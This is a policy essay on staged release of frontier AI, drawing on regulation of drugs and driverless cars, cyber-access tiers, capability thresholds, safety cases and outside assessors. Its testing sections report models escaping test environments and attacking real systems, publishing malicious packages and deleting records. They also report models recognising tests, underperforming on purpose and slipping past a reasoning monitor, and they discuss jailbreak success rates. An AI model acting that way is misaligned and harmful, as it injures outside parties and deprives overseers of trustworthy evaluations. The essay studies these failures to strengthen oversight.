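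The DMV therefore asks for other evidence. Companies report hard braking, system failures and cars that got stuck, which happen much more often than deaths. They must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, requires the safety case to cover cybersecurity and the safety of the AI itself, among other things, and lets the department consult outside experts.

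The department can grant a deployment permit only if it judges that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Covington also notes that a truckers' union, the California Teamsters, has promised to challenge the rules in court. A robotaxi company needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which sets different requirements for pilots with free rides and for services that charge fares (CPUC (2026)).

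In autumn 2026, 26 companies had permits to test with a driver, six to test without one and four to deploy, according to the California DMV (2026). The permits limit where, when and how fast the cars can drive. WeRide can test without a driver in San Jose and Santa Clara by day, at up to 50 miles an hour. Mercedes-Benz can deploy its system, which still needs a person in the driver's seat, on certain freeways by day, at up to 40 miles an hour. To change these limits, a company with a deployment permit must update its safety case and generally drive another 25,000 test miles.

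The DMV can also send a company back a stage. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then started to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour.

The next day, Cruise met officials and showed them a video that ended at the car's first stop, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023). The department learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because of the car's behaviour and because Cruise had withheld information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement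 on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show that it had fixed the problems to get its permits back, and asking for a hearing would not pause the suspension.

Before the crash, San Francisco had asked the utilities commission not to let robotaxis expand in the city until it had set safety requirements, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits quickly once it had the full video. But Cruise had kept those permits for three weeks after the crash, in part because the DMV depended on the company for evidence.

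In November 2026 the DMV used a narrower power against Waymo, Google's sister company. In June, Waymo had recalled the software of nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving freeway construction zones, and it kept the cars off freeways until it had updated them (Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

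On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, in both testing and deployment, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Rides on ordinary streets continued, and so did freeway tests with a person behind the wheel. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. The company claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, cars with a good average over all roads can still have a serious fault on one kind of road, and the DMV restricted Waymo only on the roads where the fault had appeared.

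### What carries over to AI

Many of these practices would work for an AI model that stays on its developer's servers. Much as in sentinel dosing, a developer can give the model to one trusted partner and observe what happens before giving it to the next. If the model tends to delete files by mistake, the problem then affects one company instead of twenty. As with a drug, the developer has to base the interval between partners on how quickly harm would appear.

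The practice of naming an authority to decide by a set deadline can also be applied to AI. An applicant for a European field trial knows which authority will decide and by when. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, people disagreed even after general release about whether OpenAI had needed the government's permission.

Monitoring after approval is just as useful for AI, but the Cruise case shows how it can fail. An AI developer holds most of the records of how people use its model. A regulator that relies on the developer's reports could miss what the developer leaves out, so it also needs a way to inspect the records or hear from users directly.

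Restricting a single use, as the DMV did with freeways, is harder with AI. A car's location shows whether it is on a freeway, but a request to find weaknesses in a company's network may look the same whether it comes from the company's security team or a criminal. The developer would often need to know who is asking, which is one reason to vet early users.

The comparison with drugs fails in a more basic way, because a pill contains the same molecule years after its approval, so the trial results still apply to it. AI developers update their models, and customers connect them to new tools and data, so a test from March may not describe the product people use in June. Driverless cars are a better guide because their software also changes. California requires more test miles when a company changes its cars' operating limits. A similar rule for AI could require a smaller set of tests each time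 a developer gives a model new tools or access to new kinds of data.

Open weights also differ from drugs in that anyone who downloads them can copy them without limit. In this respect, they are more like a gene drive. A small first release gives little protection if the model can spread from there, so most of the evidence has to come from tests in containment.

A drug trial measures a defined outcome, such as how many patients are alive after five years, and compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. The same method works for some narrow uses of AI. A hospital could compare how many tumours its doctors miss with and without a model's help. But people use a general-purpose model for homework, contracts, computer code and much else, and no single outcome covers all of these. California avoids part of this problem by approving driverless cars only for particular roads,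 hours and speeds. A regulator could likewise approve a model only for particular uses, although this would lose some of the benefit of a general-purpose model.

The risks of a drug trial also fall mostly on people who agreed to take part. The pedestrian in San Francisco hadn't agreed to the risk, and neither would the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model. A pilot with few users may therefore still put many people at risk. Target Malaria could ask villages for their agreement, but no developer could ask everyone whom a misused model might harm.

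Drug trials are also much slower. Phases 1 to 3 take roughly two to six years in total, while the preview of GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days. A developer who tested a model for several years would release it long after competitors had released better ones. AI developers therefore can't test for as long as drug companies do, and have to learn more from each week of testing.

The table below compares American rules for medicines, European rules for modified organisms and Californian rules for driverless cars.

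| | Medicines | Modified organisms | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed first | 20 to 100 volunteers | Laboratory or greenhouse staff | A safety driver and other road users |
| Who is exposed later | Hundreds, then up to 3,000 patients, then anyone with a prescription | Wildlife and farms near a field trial, then ecosystems and consumers across the EU | Road users near cars without a driver, then paying passengers |
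| Evidence for the next step | Animal studies, then side effects and benefits in each phase | Risk assessment and results of earlier releases | Test miles, incident data and a safety case |
| Who decides | The company between phases; the FDA before the first human dose and before sale | A national authority for field trials; other member states and the Commission can object before sale | The DMV, plus the utilities commission for robotaxis |
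| How a step is reversed | Clinical hold, new warnings or withdrawal | Suspension of a trial, a national ban or non-renewal after ten years | Suspension of a permit, or limits on place, speed, weather or fleet size |
| Changes after approval | The molecule stays the same | The organism can reproduce and evolve | Software updates and new operating limits |
| What a reversal can't undo | Injuries to patients | Injuries and the spread of organisms | Injuries from crashes |

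## The stages of an AI release

AI releases have no standard sequence like the phases of a drug trial, but they tend to go through some of the same six stages: internal deployment, outside testing, access for trusted partners, wider permissions for verified users, general release and open weights. A developer can skip a stage or stop at any of them.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with researchers at several universities.

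OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. The largest version's text was only slightly more convincing than the next largest's, which was a reason to release it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector missed about 5% of the text generated by the largest version.

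Many researchers criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2. Some accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others complained that academics couldn't check its results or study the model's faults. The lack of misuse doesn't show who was right, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI also couldn't undo any step of the release, because it had published the weights.

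OpenAI dropped this method with its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. It kept the weights private and at first let only selected developers send requests through an API. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. The developer lets people use the system but limits what they can do with it, and stops them from getting around the limits by altering or copying it. Most frontier developers now work this way and have added different limits for different users.

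Solaiman's 2023 paper on the gradient of release orders the options from most closed to most open: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. By 2026, a single model could be at several of these levels at once. Anthropic made one model broadly available as Claude Fable 5, which blocks cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders, and gave vetted organisations a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

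### What each stage can teach

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer sees and controls | What it can learn | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own employees | All use and all settings | Mistakes in real work | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Outside testing | Hired experts and government institutes | The purpose and length of access | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Yes, when the test ends |
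| Trusted partners | Tens or hundreds of vetted organisations | Who uses the model and for what | How the model performs on real systems | Yes, partner by partner |
| Verified users | People and organisations that pass an identity check | Identities, records of use and the limits on each group | Which limits obstruct honest work, and whether vetting keeps attackers out | Yes, account by account |
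| General release | Any customer | Requests, but too many for staff to read, so mostly through automatic filters | Rare harms, unexpected uses and effects of scale | Partly: it can withdraw the model, but not what users already made with it |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing | What outside users and researchers choose to report | No |

"Going back" here means ending access, not undoing harm.

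Testers and partners produce different kinds of evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This showed that the model could be dangerous, but not how much it would help a company defend itself. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used the model on its own systems and found 2,000 bugs, with a false-alarm rate its team considered better than human testers'. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports both results.

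At the partner stage, a developer can also observe use that it would normally block. *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of the model's safety documentation, reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors look for misuse by partners but don't block their requests. The safety of this approach depends on how well the developer vets its partners, but it lets the developer learn how professionals use the model when their requests aren't blocked.

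A developer can also let people benefit from a model without letting them use it directly. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. This approach could reach small companies that would never qualify as trusted partners.

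### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was worried the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year.

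A model that finds software flaws can help both the people who want to fix them and the people who want to exploit them. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, so that they could fix their software before attackers got anything comparable. In June it expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

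Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It still ruled out general release because it had no safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse and knew of no one else who did, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

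How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast they can repair their software. Suppose a hospital's records system has 100 serious flaws that the model can find in a day. If the supplier fixes ten a month and attackers get a similar model after six months, 40 flaws will still be open. Finding all 100 on the first day makes little difference unless the supplier also fixes them faster.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

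Partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That figure is from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The survey figures don't include how many of these flaws the partners fixed.

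There is a public record for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use and which volunteers often maintain. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 findings and marked 217 of them, or about 3%, as fixed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck wrote that so few fixes for nearly 38,000 findings looked like a "staggering failure". The firm also counted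 nearly 12,000 new findings since early September but only 15 new fixes.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger leaves out what partners fix in their own software. Its total is only 217, so it can't include all of Mozilla's 271 fixes. It probably also misses some fixes in other open-source projects, since VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. The ledger is a poor measure of the whole programme, but it suggests that volunteers can't keep up.

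Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster than volunteer projects can. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used an older, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. A longer head start would therefore do little for volunteer projects unless someone also gave them money or staff. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

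By then Anthropic's staff and contractors had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service offers free, regular scans to projects that sign up, but VulnCheck argues that the service moves the work of checking findings to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

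VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. The low count alone doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger or the head start worked and defenders fixed flaws before attackers could exploit them.

### Different permissions for different users

Partner programmes reach hundreds of organisations, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Developers have therefore started to give wider permissions to users who can prove who they are and what they do.

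OpenAI described three levels of access in May 2026, two weeks after it released GPT-5.5. Ordinary users get the model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders can join Trusted Access for Cyber, which blocks fewer of their requests. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses).

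OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with requests involving a known software flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw. The version for verified defenders writes one for testing a repair but refuses to run it against a live server, which GPT-5.5-Cyber does. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The company didn't say how many users have access at any level.

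In this case, general release came before the restricted preview. The early stages limit who can use a new model, while these levels limit what each person can do with it once it is on sale. A developer can use both, and can punish misuse by lowering one user's level without withdrawing the model from everyone else.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals and created three tiers. The Defense tier is open to individuals as well as organisations, so a volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply with a passport and a description of the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The Red Team tier, for organisations that test systems by attacking them, allows up to 75 users per organisation and requires evidence such as professional certificates. The Specialized tier covers tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between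 banks, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government review its applications together.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company records most members' use and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Anthropic needs the programme because its public models "block most cyber work" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Without the tiers, strict safeguards for the public would shut out many of the people who repair software.

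In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's similar arrangement for trusted partners, the Fairwind Program. Google checks each organisation's background and forbids partners to share or resell access (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). On 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and offered it first to a group of cyber defenders, with a gradual expansion to other trusted partners (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*).

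Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The restricted stage had lasted 13 days, the same as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. If serious flaws take two weeks to fix, as Anthropic found in open-source projects, many defenders would still have been fixing the first ones they found. Some had a longer head start because Google gave selected defenders an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, around the start of October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

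### Where the stages break down

Harm can begin before anyone outside the developer has access to a model. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A thief who broke into the company before then could have stolen a list of flaws that no defender had seen. A model that works on its developer's own code could also delete data or introduce a fault into the next model. Internal deployment therefore needs its own limits. The developer could start with one small team and keep the model away from the internet and important systems until that team has used it for a while.

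Publishing the weights removes most of the protection that earlier stages relied on. Users can remove the content filters and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

A model's good safety record while hosted is weak evidence that its weights are safe to publish. Before publication, testers should test the model as an attacker could use it, without the filters and after further training. Delaying publication can also reduce the danger. If a model's main risk is that it finds flaws in software, its weights become less dangerous as people fix those flaws, although volunteer-run projects might take a long time to fix theirs.

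Competitors also limit how much time a careful developer can gain. In late October, less than seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Gemini 4 Carbon beat rival models on tests of finding software flaws, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). Once Google released it to the public, attackers' access to such abilities depended on Google's safeguards as well as Anthropic's. A developer that skips the early stages can end everyone else's head start, and may win customers by doing so.

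Early access favours the companies that receive it. Anthropic's launch partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to protect their customers without the model. A large bank on the list could repair its systems months before a small one. Starting with large suppliers makes sense because one repair in widely used software protects everyone who uses it, but this doesn't justify leaving a competitor out for longer than the vetting takes. Published conditions and quick decisions, as in Anthropic's Defense tier, are fairer than invitations.

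One can also argue that restricted release adds little. If a developer's tests reliably find dangerous abilities, its safeguards resist attack and its monitors catch misuse, a small first group of users has little left to discover, especially if each new model is only slightly better than the last. The developer could then release the model to everyone at once with almost no loss of safety.

No developer is known to do all of this well. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Some improvements are also large, as Mozilla's tenfold increase shows. Restricted release is a second line of defence for when the tests or safeguards fail, and it matters most when a new model is much more capable than anything already available.

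For a hosted model, a developer could start by withholding the features that make misuse easier. These include fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, and powerful software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks by itself. The developer could first offer these features to trusted users, or to few enough unknown users that its staff can watch each one closely.

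## What must be shown before access widens

Suppose a developer has given a new model to 20 trusted partners and now wants to sell it to everyone. The model is good at finding flaws in software, so it may help attackers break into company networks. Before widening access, the developer has to say what harm it fears, test the model and its safeguards, and convince whoever decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. After the release, the developer has to watch for signs that its assessment was wrong.

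### The harm and the threshold

A description of a risk should name the attacker, the target and the damage, so that testers know what to try. "The model might help hackers" is too vague to test. Aטester can work with a more specific description, such as "a criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to shut down a hospital's records system", and can ignore help that would only save a skilled government team a few hours.

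The developer then sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical under the framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

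OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at this level, on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI drafted most of the original framework in December 2023, and by August 2026 it considered that version obsolete for models that can hack on their own (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has a threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches by giving attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set formal thresholds for biological and similar weapons and for automated AI research, but listed cyberattacks only as a subject for further study. Anthropic nevertheless withheld Mythos Preview from general release in 2026. When a company withholds a model without a formal threshold,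 outsiders cannot predict when it will do so again.

### Testing the model

To tell whether a model has reached the threshold, testers have to get the best performance out of it that an attacker could. They switch off its filters, give it suitable tools and let it try many times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include this aim. A one-hour test would miss what a criminal could do by running the model for a week.

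Testers also need a safety margin, because a model can improve between tests. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each threshold. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for cyberattacks but not the threshold, so the company tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective training compute or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI got a similar margin when it began treating Astra as a possible Critical model because early test results left it unable to rule this out.

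The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview broke into a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then spent five months working with a security firm to build a much harder network, Zero Energy. It follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in.

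GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

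These results are strong evidence that the models can break into a well-secured network without human help, and AISI agrees that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They don't show how often the models would succeed against security staff who respond to an intrusion, or what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on.

The security company Irregular got a different result in its own test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. A developer relying on this test alone could reasonably have rated the model below Critical.

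When tests disagree like this, a success should count for more than a failure, because one success shows that a model has an ability. If a model fails ten times out of ten, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 26%, and an attacker who pays $168 a run can afford far more than ten runs.

Tests also become too easy quickly. Both Astra models beat the Zero Energy network the first time AISI tested them on it, so it can't be used to measure how much better the next model is. Results can also come too late for outsiders to use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it about a week later, and AISI published the results on 1 December.

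### Testing the safeguards

If the developer in the example gets results like these, it can't argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous. The case for general release then depends on the safeguards.

OpenAI tested Astra's with requests that use tricks, known as jailbreaks, to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is

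1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

If the developer closed the account after three attempts, the chance would be only 23%. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers can open new accounts, but refusals protect much better when the developer also watches for repeated attempts. The developer should also measure how many honest security researchers a strict limit would stop. OpenAI applies tighter limits only to accounts it considers higher risk.

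### Behaviour that tests miss

A model may also break into a network without an attacker asking it to, because doing so helps it finish a task. Testers therefore have to find out what the model will do, as well as what it can do. AISI considers such tests "still nascent" (*Investigating models for misalignment*).

Limited internal deployment has caught problems that tests missed. In July 2026 OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model designed for long tasks after the model failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI then used these failures to write new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About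 AI Loss of Control Risk*. A 24-hour review is evidently too short to show how a model behaves on tasks that take several days.

Models can also recognise tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reports that, in replays of an earlier test, newer Claude models attacked real targets less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better because they suspect a test. Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's own replays, they had always stated beforehand, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and they might have held back in a real one.

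Tests of ability have a similar weakness. GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. A model that did this without instructions could seem to be below a threshold it had already passed. Although OpenAI's evidence comes largely from cases in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests, a low score is now weaker evidence of limited ability than it used to be.

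### When a test reaches real systems

Several tests in 2026 harmed or threatened people who weren't involved in them. In July an OpenAI research model got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm during one of its own tests. AISI found that models had tried 19 times to attack real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of these cases (Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). In one case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project, but the developer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

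Anthropic disclosed four more incidents between July and September. In each, an outside partner had built a test that was supposed to be offline, but a mistake had left it connected to the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. Another Claude model mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied the company's user data and deleted records.

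Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and missed an incident from January, which it found only in August. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe.

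In a replay of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models in similar tests. Anthropic's new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. But when Anthropic checked which monitors would have caught the original incidents, it found that one that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real. A monitor therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own account of its actions.

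Testing is an unusually dangerous stage of release because testers use the model without its filters before anyone has shown that it is safe, so it needs its own safety requirements. Before the developer in the example starts a test, someone who didn't build the test environment should confirm that the model can't reach outside systems. Staff should also watch the test live and be able to stop it immediately.

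Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI is adding live monitoring and finer control over what models can reach.

But a closed environment makes tests less realistic. AISI had given the models internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. A reasonable compromise is to start offline and, if the results are unclear, allow access to a short list of systems whose owners have agreed.

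### Writing the safety case

A safety case turns the results into an argument that someone can check. For the model in the example, the main claim might be that six months of general release won't noticeably increase serious break-ins. The developer could support it with three smaller claims: that the safeguards stop most attackers, that monitoring finds the others before they do much damage, and that the company can withdraw the model within an hour. Each needs its own evidence. If outside experts get past the safeguards in an afternoon, the first claim fails and the main claim depends entirely on the other two.

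In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models' risks and the safeguards against them.

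The main weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to sell the model also writes the argument for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, therefore proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders try to verify or disprove each of the developer's claims. This works only if the claims are specific. For example, an outsider could use a drill to disprove "we can withdraw the model within an hour", but has no way to disprove "our monitoring is robust".

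### Outside assessors

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a company's monitors covered all of its internal use.

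In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR access similar to that of its own staff. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other assessors get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some material is kept secret because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR is also investigating the four testing incidents under a separate agreement, which lasts eight weeks unless both sides extend it.

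In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They study its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring, each within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo Research may also publicly describe the limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture problems such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

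OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks that assessors have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies, and no payment that depends on the findings. A right to redact is hard to reconcile with full editorial control, but some redaction is necessary because a report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. An assessor should at least be able to state whether the redacted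 material would change the conclusion.

Apollo Research and Transluce mainly study models that misbehave on their own. For a model that criminals might use, the developer would also need testers like AISI or Irregular, who measure its ability to attack networks.

### Who decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The table is based on a detailed account of that document in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

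| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment without live internet | Containment and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour, including replays of past coding tasks, and of how easily monitors can follow it |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages and the company's source code | Training to behave well, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside tests |
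| Release | Customers' tools and data | Training to behave well, filters and investigations of misuse | None, as this is the last stage |

OpenAI considers letting staff use a model a major change in risk, because the model's mistakes can then affect the company's own systems. For Astra, it added a behavioural test that could block internal use. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

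At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils make this decision.

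In all three companies, the people who decide on a release work for the business that earns money from it. They know the model best and can act quickly, but their company loses money if they delay, while the harm from a mistake falls on others, such as a hospital whose network fails. Publishing the advisory group's recommendation whenever leadership rejects it would make inconvenient advice harder to ignore.

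### Monitoring, pauses and rollback

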